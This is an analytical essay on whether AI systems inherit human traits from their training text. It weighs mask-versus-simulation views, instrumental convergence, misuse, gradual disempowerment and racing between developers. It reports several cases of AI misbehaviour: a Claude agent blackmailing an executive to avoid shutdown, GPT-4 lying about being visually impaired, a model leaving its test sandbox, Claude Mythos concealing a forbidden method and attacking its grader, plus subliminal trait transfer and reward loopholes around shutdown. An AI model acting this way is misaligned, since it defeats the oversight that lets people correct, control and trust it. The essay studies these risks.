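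People can keep making this mistake even after someone points it out. The magazine artist might reply that advanced aliens would discover how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. The same objection applies to Gawdat's belief that a superior intelligence will arrive at "pro-life" values, because a system without those values would need a reason to adopt them.

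Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a huge map on which humanity is a tiny dot, and suggested that two AI designs could differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will be like a person, but a weaker reason to expect that it won't be, because developers don't pick designs at random. They train all the leading systems on human writing, which could make those systems more like us.

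Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares also apply the warning to arguments that favour their own conclusion. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that AI systems will take revenge for unpaid work. They expect AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. They object to assuming human-like emotions in a machine "without further argument". But Marks and colleagues do offer a further argument, that the model may be predicting a resentful character. To answer it, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that predicting people does not make a system human-like.

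### The actress in the bar

*Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* gives the example of an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She studies them individually, so she can tell what Alice would say from what Carol would say. Nobody would expect her to become drunk by doing this. She would not feel drunk even if someone asked her to pick one of the regulars and behave exactly as she predicted that person would.

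The argument has several premises:

1. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting a huge number of different individuals. The machinery for that job differs from the machinery for being one of them.
2. Taking on a trait can ruin the predictions. If the actress got drunk, she might confuse Alice with Carol. An algorithm that kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore adjust it away from drunkenness.
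3. People have a shortcut that a model lacks. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, a person can become slightly angry and notice what follows, because all human brains have the same basic structure. A model begins training with nothing similar to use as a template.
4. Good forecasting rarely works by re-enacting the event. A forecaster often has to keep several possibilities open at once, and even a detailed simulation does not usually turn the forecaster into the thing it simulates.

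Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model can sound angry or kind without being so. They write that even a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would give a moving performance of kindness, but the kindness "wouldn't be real."

Their example of the chess computer Deep Blue supports part of this. In 1996 it sacrificed a pawn against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who called the sacrifice "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had found the move by searching through a huge number of positions, with no passion for chess and no wish to be the best. Human-like behaviour can therefore come from a process nothing like human thought. But Deep Blue did not learn by predicting what people would say, so the example isn't conclusive evidence about what happens inside a system that did.

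Drunkenness is also a convenient example because it impairs the skill the actress needs, which ambition and resentment may not do. A bitter actress could still be excellent at predicting how drunk people behave, and an algorithm that adjusted her brain only to improve her predictions would not be expected to remove the bitterness. There is no obvious reason it would create bitterness either, so the argument does put the burden of proof on those who expect a model to share the feelings it predicts.

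The point about shared brains is strongest at the start of training. By the end, a model has built some machinery for representing human traits, and work by Lu and colleagues suggests that it uses some of this machinery to produce the Assistant's behaviour. Gemini's Pokémon games are also a problem for the actress argument, because an actress who was only performing panic would keep playing sensibly, whereas Gemini's reasoning got worse. But difficult positions may have caused both the panicked language and the bad play.

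The most important reply is that a system playing a character acts as that character would. If the actress drives home exactly as drunk Carol would, she endangers pedestrians as much as Carol would, even though she is sober. Similarly, an AI system with access to a company's accounts could do real damage by doing whatever it predicts a vengeful employee would do, whether or not anything inside the system feels vengeful.

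The actress argument therefore does not remove the inherited danger. At most it adds a second one, that something behind the character has aims of its own. The story does not establish this second danger, because it starts with a person who already has aims, such as paying rent and building a career, before she plays the character. A network that has only learned to predict text may have no aims apart from those of the characters it produces.

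### A mask or a simulation engine

Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views of what lies behind the Assistant. In one, the language model is a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. It has its own aims, possibly incomprehensible ones, and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. It could distort the Assistant's behaviour to suit those aims, just as an actor playing Hamlet could make Hamlet demand higher pay for actors. It could also stop playing the Assistant altogether in a situation unlike anything in its training.

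In the other picture, the model is like an engine that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. Any aims belong to the Assistant. The engine works out what such a person would probably do, and doesn't use the Assistant for purposes of its own.

If the simulation picture is right, making an AI system safe mostly means giving the Assistant a good character. On the mask picture, though, even a perfect character might reveal little about what the system will eventually do.

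Some possibilities lie in between. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system as a whole deceives the user even though neither character lies. Marks and colleagues call this the router view. The part that chooses between characters would have something like an aim, but probably a simple one that developers could guess from the training.

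A well-behaved assistant is consistent with all these pictures, so telling them apart requires looking at unusual situations. A hidden agent should pursue the same aims whichever character the model plays, including aims that don't suit the character. If there is only a simulation engine, the aims should change with the character, and outside a conversation the model should just continue documents plausibly.

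Researchers have made some observations of this kind, with mixed results. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model treated the words as part of a computer file and continued with technical settings that might come next. It wrote no poem and showed no sign of a plan. Marks and colleagues see this as evidence against the stronger versions of the mask picture, since finished models usually show no more sign of coherent goals outside chats than base models do.

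Another experiment counts against the idea that a finished model is purely a predictor. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle, a kind of task it tends to choose, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the finished model generally gave higher odds to the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically gave both outcomes about even odds.

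The Assistant was not speaking in that test, yet its preferences affected the text. A hidden agent with the same preferences could explain this. So could a model that had learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or one in which the Assistant's traits had leaked into everything it wrote. Marks and colleagues think that their observations, taken together, hardly favour either a hidden agent or the explanations without one. The preferences were also familiar ones for the Assistant. An aim too alien for any character to have would be much better evidence of a shoggoth. But a capable hidden agent might conceal such an aim, so not finding one is only limited reassurance.

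### How reward training could change the answer

Networks can learn to pursue goals without imitating anyone. As Marks and colleagues point out, researchers have trained networks from random starting settings to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, using rewards and no human games. These networks were not trained on any human writing, so whatever pursues victory in them cannot be a character from it.

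Language models already have characters available when reward training begins, and Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that training to use them. One is that later training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and the other is that adapting an existing character is an easy way to earn the reward. Similarly, arms, wings and flippers all evolved from the same forelimb bones rather than as entirely new limbs.

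Both reasons could weaken. More reward training gives a model more opportunity to learn new ways of pursuing goals, and some rewards may be hard to earn by acting like a person. Marks and colleagues suggest tasks such as interpreting data from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly, which are not quite like anything a character in a novel does. Training that rewards results can also teach a model to exploit the scoring, whether or not a helpful character would.

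The people who proposed the persona model haven't noticed such a change so far. Their informal impression is that the model predicted behaviour as well after post-training grew in 2025 as it did before, though they accept that it could become much less useful. The training data for future models will also include text about today's assistants, which might provide a ready-made AI character to build on, even if that character gradually became less human.

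### Does the argument need a single goal?

Amodei objects that the convergence argument assumes one narrow goal. In the version he has in mind, developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model learns this, treats the real world as one more task, and seeks power there too. Amodei thinks people have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He has worked with AI systems for over a decade, and says it is very hard to predict from theory what a model will generalise from millions of training situations.

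Yudkowsky has replied that the number of goals makes no difference. A system with the goals of making paperclips and staples needs metal, energy and time for either, and a shutdown would prevent both. Theorists talk about one goal because it makes the example easier to follow, but Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals. This is a good answer to the objection that the argument assumes a single goal. Extra goals would make a system safer only if some of them weighed against taking power, for example a strong preference for leaving people in charge of their own affairs.

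But Amodei also doubts that models choose their actions purely by consequences. In his view, post-training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve. One programming assistant might ask which actions would make the software most likely to get finished, and notice that controlling every computer in the world would help. Another might have learned to do what good programmers do. It may understand why seizing the computers would help, but it keeps writing code. Most people, similarly, could name several ways to become more powerful but never try any of them.

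Those who expect ruthless AI often accept that today's models resemble the second assistant. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* predicts that future superintelligence will nevertheless lie and steal whenever that serves its ends, unless somebody invents new techniques to prevent it, because planning by consequences works. Nobody could have landed people on the Moon by habit alone, so developers who want such results will build systems that plan this way, and any who refuse may lose to their competitors. Amodei himself notes that models become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks.

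This reply may well be right, but it depends on how companies and governments behave rather than on the nature of intelligence. It also does not show how far systems must go in that direction to be useful. A model might plan carefully within a task, as an engineer plans a bridge, without treating the whole world as a means to finishing it.

The two sides also differ about probability, though less starkly than Amodei suggests. He describes his opponents as believing that training will "inevitably" lead AI to seek power. A segment of Liron Shapira's podcast episode *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, a discussion of the essay with MIRI's Harlan Stewart, labels that description a strawman. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls it "very likely" that superintelligent AI would pursue the wrong goals. It also reports that MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above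 90% if governments do not intervene soon. That is still far from Amodei's view that catastrophe is only a real possibility.

### Signs of unhuman thinking

Some of what language models do is hard to imagine in a person. Marks and colleagues note that models with advanced mathematical skills have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out privately that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Meaningless-looking strings of words and punctuation can also make some models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse.

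Marks and colleagues think these oddities mostly arise because the model lacks the ability to portray a knowledgeable assistant well, so they are weak evidence for the shoggoth. They compare the mistakes to those of a novelist who has a character say that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right figure, which is closer to the model's case. The error would suggest a hidden agenda only if it served some other purpose, such as a coded message.

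In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a preference through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write long lists of numbers, and removed anything that was not a number. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a message about owls that any reader could decode. Instead, training on the numbers seems to have moved the copy's parameters closer to those of the model that wrote them.

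The experiment is good evidence that models learn in ways people do not, since no person could acquire a love of owls from a list of numbers. But liking owls is a human trait, so the result is poor evidence that models have goals unlike ours. It is more worrying for anyone who hopes to control what models inherit, because a developer could inspect every line of such training data and find nothing wrong.

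Models' private reasoning can also drift from ordinary language. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in ways that were hard to follow. Researchers worry that further reward training could produce "neuralese", a private language that helps a model solve problems but that people cannot read.

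Strangely worded reasoning does not necessarily mean that a model has strange goals. A mathematician's notes may be unreadable to anyone else and still be only about the theorem. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory predicts neuralese, or reasoning that humans can't read. If a model treats its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, the text should remain readable, but there is less reason to expect this if the model treats the text as scratch work. Unreadable reasoning would still make a hidden goal harder to detect, whether the goal came from human writing or elsewhere.

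## The case that the danger lies with people and institutions

Some critics doubt that AI has dangerous goals of its own. In their view, people who fear an AI takeover assume that a clever machine will want what ambitious humans want. These critics worry more about what people will do with AI. Criminals and governments could use it to do more harm, and institutions could hand so much work to machines that they no longer need the public.

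### Horns and the urge to rule

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker writes that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on one species of primate, not to intelligence. He finds it telling that few people who predict an AI catastrophe imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

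Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire to dominate. People came to associate the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win status and leave more offspring. But horns also help an animal win fights, and they don't make it want to fight. Male Asian elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, while the females, presumably no less intelligent, live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy.

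The argument runs as follows:

1. Animals, including people, evolved a drive to dominate where it brought them more food, mates or offspring.
2. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals. It does not supply the goals.
3. AI systems did not evolve by competing to survive and breed.
4. A machine will therefore have no drive to dominate unless somebody builds one in.

People who fear AI mostly accept the second step, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom concluded that a highly intelligent machine might have almost any goal, while Pinker and LeCun conclude that it will have only the goals people give it. The two sides therefore disagree about how a machine gets its goals. The argument's third step rules out natural selection as a source of the drive, but it leaves a gap because there could be other sources.

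Not everyone who fears AI makes the mistake Pinker describes. Yudkowsky warned against it, and a reply to the sceptic Michael Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that such warnings are common in writing on AI safety. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, Pinker again called most such scenarios "preposterous". Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he discussed a scenario that Alexander helped write. In it, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become "too much of an impediment". The charge of projection does not answer this story, because the AI kills people for being in its way and shows no alpha-male psychology.

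### Other ways to acquire the drive

People evolved the urge to dominate and have written about it a lot. A model trained on their writing could pick up the behaviour without having evolved. This was easier to overlook in 2015 or 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends the projection argument with this problem in mind. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (Human Progress, 2026), he discusses a simulation in which Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. Claude found evidence that an executive was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it unless the executive cancelled a plan to shut the agent down. Boudry calls the set-up "ludicrous and ham-fisted", because every detail pointed towards blackmail, and sympathetic colleagues mourned the agent like a friend facing execution. He thinks Claude was continuing a story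 about office intrigue the way such stories usually go.

But Boudry grants that people lie and manipulate, that models learn from what people write, and that later training may not remove all of this behavior. He thinks this is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, even if a model is only playing a role. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the same point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Boudry's concession is a large one, because the original argument was that a machine would not behave like a ruthless human, and he claims only that a machine behaving that way would have no real intent behind it.

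A well-known story about GPT-4 shows how people and a model can both contribute to a deception. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that the model had hired a worker to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine points out that Harari left out the researchers' role. They had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and reminded it of their plan when it lost track. The excuse, though, seems to have come from the model, and Quanta traces it to the many online descriptions of visually impaired people struggling with these puzzles.

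The other standard answer is instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gain power. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a version of this argument to Quanta. Mitchell replied that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure of getting it. That is true, but people also care about other things, such as friends, sleep and staying out of legal trouble. Her example shows that an intelligent agent can pursue a goal in moderation, but not that a machine would have whatever makes people moderate.

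Boudry's example is a chess program, which never resists being switched off just before checkmate. But the program can only move chess pieces, and its calculations don't include its power supply. An agent that reads a company's email may have access to the exact time of its own shutdown and the name of the person who ordered it.

Boudry also suggests that developers give AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running, and add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. The rule is hard to get right. Suppose a system scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 if someone switches it off first. It gets 0 if it accepts the shutdown, 0 if it resists and the operators notice, and 1 if it resists and they don't notice. Resisting therefore never lowers its score, and any chance of going unnoticed makes resistance worthwhile. The designers would have to make accepting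 shutdown worth at least as much as resisting, and then make sure that training produced a system with that preference. Developers train language models by example and reward, so they cannot simply write the rule into the model and rely on it.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, makes a deeper objection. He argues that a machine could care about survival only if it had something like a body that it constantly had to maintain, and that survival would then be its central concern rather than a step towards fetching coffee. A living cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it falls apart, so things can be good or bad for it, whereas what a chatbot writes has no effect on whether the chatbot continues to exist. Di Paolo may be right about caring, but a system could still block its own shutdown because it had calculated that this would help with a task, just as a chess program protects its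 queen without caring about it.

Defenders of the projection argument make an exception for machines that evolve. The sociologist Ellis Cashmore, in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (2026), says that people wrongly attribute human drives to AI, but adds that a system that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself. Boudry agrees, and thinks governments should probably ban AI that replicates itself. He compares current AI development to domesticating animals, because people choose to keep the systems that are friendly and obedient. That is reassuring only if people choose well, since breeding bulldogs for flat faces has left many of them struggling to breathe.

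Pinker's early version also assumed that engineers would have plenty of time. He wrote in 2015 that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", which would let engineers correct problems at every stage, as they had with cars and table saws. Later progress has weakened this part of the argument. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander notes that in 2022 Pinker doubted whether larger models would overcome failures at simple arithmetic, and that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Engineers may still add safeguards, but they have much less time to learn from small accidents than Pinker expected.

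### Who left the door open

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball objects to the way people describe AI accidents. He discusses an OpenAI model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment but got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. News reports said it had "gone rogue". Mitchell pointed out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking, had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and could have switched it off at any time if they had been watching. An independent report for OpenAI referred to AI "agents" with "workstreams" and "recruiters", and Ball thinks such language shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

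Ball is right that OpenAI was responsible, but the model's behaviour also matters. If a zookeeper leaves a cage open, the zoo is at fault, but the danger depends on whether the animal inside is a rabbit or a tiger. If a large company forgot to watch a model it was testing, the ability to switch the model off gave less protection than it seemed to.

Ball also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from fraud, child abuse images, stolen artistic work and political deepfakes. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he adds that AI companies have set the terms of the debate to their own advantage, because a product that could destroy the world sounds very powerful. Both criticisms concern the effects of saying that AI might kill everyone. They do not show that the warning is false, since a company can profit from a true one, but they do give regulators a reason to ask how estimates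 of the risk were reached. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Ball complains that hardly anyone has asked how he arrived at that figure.

### Vallor's mirror

Shannon Vallor, who worked at Google as an AI ethicist before moving to the University of Edinburgh, accepts that AI reproduces human patterns but denies that this makes it anything like a person. In *AI Is the Black Mirror* (Nautilus, 2024), she compares a chatbot to a bathroom mirror. The reflection looks right but has no warmth or depth, and nobody believes there is a second face behind the glass. Similarly, a model can reflect human reasoning, wit or grief although nothing in it thinks or grieves.

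AI could also amplify human patterns, as a shaving mirror enlarges whatever is in front of it. A model that favours the most common phrases and assumptions in its training text will make them even more common.

Vallor worries most about how AI affects the people who see themselves in it. She says that after her talks, someone often tells her that human minds are also just machines for predicting words. She once told a leading figure in AI that justice has no mathematical solution, because people's values conflict and they have to negotiate. He replied, "I think that just means you're bad at math." If people come to see their own judgment as a slow and unreliable version of what a machine does, they may stop using that judgment. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor objects even to the word "superhuman", because calling AI superhuman reduces being human to solving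 problems quickly.

Vallor said in 2024 that models only recirculate existing patterns "with slight statistical variations". A reflection of existing mathematics would not have contained a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so her comparison of AI to a mirror now understates what AI can do. That doesn't refute her separate claim that AI has no experiences, since a machine could solve famous problems without feeling anything. The mirror comparison is also less useful for AI agents because, unlike a mirror, an agent that reflects a swindler's habits can transfer money.

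Vallor describes a threat to the "existential significance of human life". This is existential in a looser sense than Bostrom's, because people who have lost confidence in their own judgment can regain it if they still have the power to act on it. Vallor also sees a political danger, since authoritarians have long claimed that ordinary people are unfit to govern themselves, and she thinks AI has revived that claim. But her evidence is mostly conversations, which can't show how common these beliefs are or whether they would last.

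### Human malice with better tools

AI can increase the harm people do even if it has no motives of its own. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales describes several kinds of misuse. Attackers could use AI to find weaknesses in the software that runs hospitals and power grids. A government could use it to recognise faces in huge amounts of video and to infer private facts, such as someone's mental health, from social media posts. Propagandists could generate a different message for every voter. A group that could not make a biological weapon on its own might be able to make one with advice from an AI.

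Pinker was sceptical of such plots in 2015. Like Amodei, he thought that the skill and the desire for mass murder rarely occur in the same person. He argued that even someone with both would have to recruit loyal, competent and silent accomplices, and the plot would have to escape detection, betrayal and bad luck. The chance of success is tiny because it requires so many unlikely things to happen together.

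This explains well why such attacks have been rare, but AI could raise several of the probabilities at once. Suppose 1,000 people want to kill millions. Each has a 1% chance of getting the necessary skill, a 10% chance of assembling a reliable team, a 20% chance of avoiding detection and a 50% chance that the weapon works. These invented figures give each person one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If AI raises the chance of having the skill to 20%, and of having a team or a substitute for one to 50%, each person has one chance in 100. The expected number rises to 10, although nobody has become more malicious. Defenders would have AI too, but to cancel the increase through detection alone, they would have to cut the chance of avoiding detection from 20% to 0.2%.

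A ruler could do even more damage than a terrorist. Drones could replace soldiers who might refuse his orders, and software could replace many of the informers and censors who might change sides. This would be an existential catastrophe only if the dictatorship were permanent, which would also require a secure way to pass on power and no foreign rival strong enough to overthrow it.

AI is most useful to a dictator when it does exactly what he wants, so this danger can be greatest when developers have succeeded in making AI obedient. A company that removed its model's tendency to rebel would make it safer in that respect, but also more useful to a dictator. A model that refused to help with a coup would avoid this problem, but it would have to judge for itself which orders were legitimate, and it could be wrong.

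Some people who fear misuse do not accept the projection argument. The journalist Carl Franzen, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), worries much more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other than about AI acting alone. One reason he gives is that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. Pinker and LeCun can't agree with that, because they hold that intelligence supplies no values. The case for worrying about misuse is stronger without Franzen's assumption, because it requires only that some people have bad aims and that AI would help them.

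### When institutions stop needing people

Misuse requires someone who means harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control of its future even if nobody does. It first argues that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of voting, laws and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. An institution that treats these people too badly will damage itself.

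The process would then go roughly like this:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most kinds of work, including management, policy advice, entertainment and even companionship.
2. Companies, ministries and armies replace people with AI for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed. Those that refuse fall behind and lose influence to those that don't.
3. Institutions need people less, so they lose much of their practical reason to look after them.
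4. The formal controls weaken too. Consumers with no wages have little influence over what companies produce, and a strike is pointless if nobody needs the strikers.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that depend on AI use their wealth to shape the law, and a culture produced mostly by machines may teach people that the arrangement is natural.
6. Eventually people can no longer redirect the system, even if most of them want to. They may keep a comfortable life for a while, or they may lose the resources they need to survive.

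If AI did nearly all the work, workers would still have the legal right to strike, but it would no longer give them any power. A government that raises 60 of every 100 dollars of revenue by taxing wages would lose most of its income in a general strike, and hospitals and railways would close within days. If AI did nearly all the work and wage taxes raised only 5 of every 100 dollars, a strike by the same proportion of workers would cost the government very little, and the hospitals would stay open.

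Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some political scientists argue that their governments answer less to citizens because they have less need to tax them. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive even when a government depends less on its people's work. AI would be a harder test, because it could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

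The harm in this story could occur even if every AI system were honest, unbiased and perfectly obedient to the company or ministry that owns it. Bales calls such harms systemic because they come from the actions of many agents rather than from one culprit or event. He also argues that several such harms together could be much worse than their sum. For example, if disinformation keeps voters from agreeing on what is happening, they will find it hard to organise a response to mass unemployment, and people who have lost their jobs may be easier to mislead. Bales claims only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study.

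The weakest part of the argument is the step from lost bargaining power to permanent loss of control. Societies already support many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners. People could keep the vote and tax the companies that own the AI, and a very rich economy could support everyone with a small share of its output. They could also ask honest AI advisers to warn them while there was still time. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on people, and that a vote matters only if officials and soldiers respect the result. Voters have never lost every other form of power, so we can't tell from history whether that respect would survive.

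### Why careful people might race

Many insiders think AI developers can't slow down, or at least don't, even if these dangers are foreseeable. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In his history of the field, Sebastian Mallaby similarly finds that competition has overridden both personal commitments to safety and the systems meant to protect it, according to the RealClearBooks review *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026).

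A simple model with invented figures shows why good intentions might not be enough. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both are careful or both hurry, they share it equally. If only one hurries, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that hurries adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, after which neither company is worth anything.

| | Company B is careful | Company B hurries |
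|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | A: 50, B: 50, catastrophe 0% | A: 19, B: 76, catastrophe 5% |
| Company A hurries | A: 76, B: 19, catastrophe 5% | A: 45, B: 45, catastrophe 10% |

Each company earns more by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry, and each earns 45 instead of the 50 it would have earned if neither had, with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that neither wanted. An enforceable agreement would make the choice easy, because they would be choosing only between 50 each and 45 each. Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of AI, which Franzen describes, is an attempt to reach an agreement like this.

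But the table leaves out everyone else's losses. If each company counted a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, not just the end of its business, hurrying alone would be worth 26, compared with 50 for both being careful. Being careful would be the better choice even if the other company hurried. The race returns if both companies underestimate the danger and think that hurrying adds only half a percentage point to the risk. Hurrying alone then seems worth about 75. The race thus comes partly from incentives and partly from two familiar human failings, caring too little about other people's losses and underestimating risks that stand in the way of something one wants.

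Companies can behave worse than the people in them. Mitchell told Quanta that she admires an article by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who observes that large corporations already pursue one goal, increasing shareholder value, at any cost to the world. On this view, people who fear a ruthless machine are describing capitalism without realising it. Chiang means to deflate that fear, but if he is right about corporations, there is still reason to worry about AI, because corporations decide what AI systems are rewarded for.

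### If the inherited flaws were gone

Misuse, gradual disempowerment and competitive pressure neither depend on the inheritance view nor contradict it. Even if developers could remove every inherited vice from every model, a terrorist could still disguise a request for help, a ministry could still replace its clerks with AI, and two companies could still race to build something neither understood. If these dangers are more likely than inherited flaws to end in catastrophe, inherited flaws are not the main danger, but they could still be a real one. Competition would also make inherited flaws more dangerous, because a company in a hurry has less time to notice a flaw such as paranoia in its new model.

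Vallor denies that AI systems have motives but agrees that they reproduce human patterns, so she disagrees with the inheritance view mainly about where to look for the harm. The original projection argument is the only one of these arguments that directly contradicts the inheritance view. Its claim that a system will be harmless unless someone deliberately builds in a drive for power is false if training on human writing can produce power-seeking habits by accident.

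Traits that a model inherits from human writing could also make misuse easier or harder. A model that had learned to flatter the powerful would be very useful to a dictator, but one that had learned from the same writing why some soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd might be much less useful.

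## The case that human likeness makes AI safer

Some people think AI is safer because it learns from human writing. A system that has picked up human concepts, and perhaps some human values, should be easier to understand, predict and correct. They accept that the system may learn human vices too, but they would rather deal with those familiar faults than with a system whose goals are unfamiliar.

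### A diet of human data

In *You Are What You Eat*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2015) argued that machines that learned from the record of human life online would probably divide up the world much as people do, and might even apply emotional and ethical labels in roughly the same way. He reasoned that a machine with general intelligence would need general knowledge of the world, and that the largest store of it was this online record, which ranged from shopping habits to pictures of cats. Many writers at the time instead expected learning machines to become alien intelligences, because engineers could not read what the machines had learned.

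Clark called the idea tentative and a little playful, but he was right about where general-purpose AI would get its knowledge. He accepted that such machines might turn on people, but suspected they would do so in "all-too-familiar" ways. He hoped people could avoid this by giving the machines respect and freedom. That hope is less convincing than the prediction. People understand greed and revenge well and still fight wars over both, and giving a power-seeking machine more freedom would be a poor remedy.

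### Alignment by default

This idea has since developed into "alignment by default", the claim that the ordinary way of building AI may produce systems that do roughly what people want. The 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* gave this about a 10% chance. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) is more optimistic, and argues that people should expect at least partial alignment from models that learn to predict human text.

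The argument starts from the norms in language. People are expected to keep promises and answer accusations, and anyone who offers an excuse accepts that there was a standard to meet. A model that has to continue an email beginning "I know I said I'd come on Saturday" will predict badly unless it has learned that people who break a promise usually apologise or give a reason. Learning to make a huge number of such predictions gives the model a rough sense of what people consider fair, honest or harmful. Post-training then only has to make the helpful part of what the model has learned more likely, much as in the persona selection model.

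The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), also compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it could not make them want to spread their genes as widely as possible, because until recently nobody had that concept. It gave them cruder desires, such as the desire for sex, which people can now satisfy without having children by using contraception. A language model, by contrast, has a concept of honesty before post-training begins, so developers can aim the training at that concept.

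AI faults that resemble human ones may also respond to remedies that work on people. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had, in rare cases, used a forbidden method to find an answer and then solved the problem again by a permitted method to avoid detection. Students sometimes do something similar when they copy an answer and then invent the working. Cosmos Institute therefore recommends measures that help with people, such as clearer instructions, better checking and rewards for admitting partial failure.

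But these remedies work on students partly because the teacher is in charge. When another model rejected Mythos's work on a coding task, Mythos tried to attack the grader. Its faults may have been familiar, but it could also find unknown security holes in much of the software people use every day, which few cheating students can do.

Carlsmith thinks people should learn from AI models' good behaviour as well as their bad behaviour. Many people became more worried in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney and threatened users. He argues that if that incident was evidence that alignment is hard, the rarity of similar incidents since is evidence that it is easier than they feared. He also noted in 2025 that models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a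 model doing so for a strange long-term goal of its own, though he warned that this could change fast.

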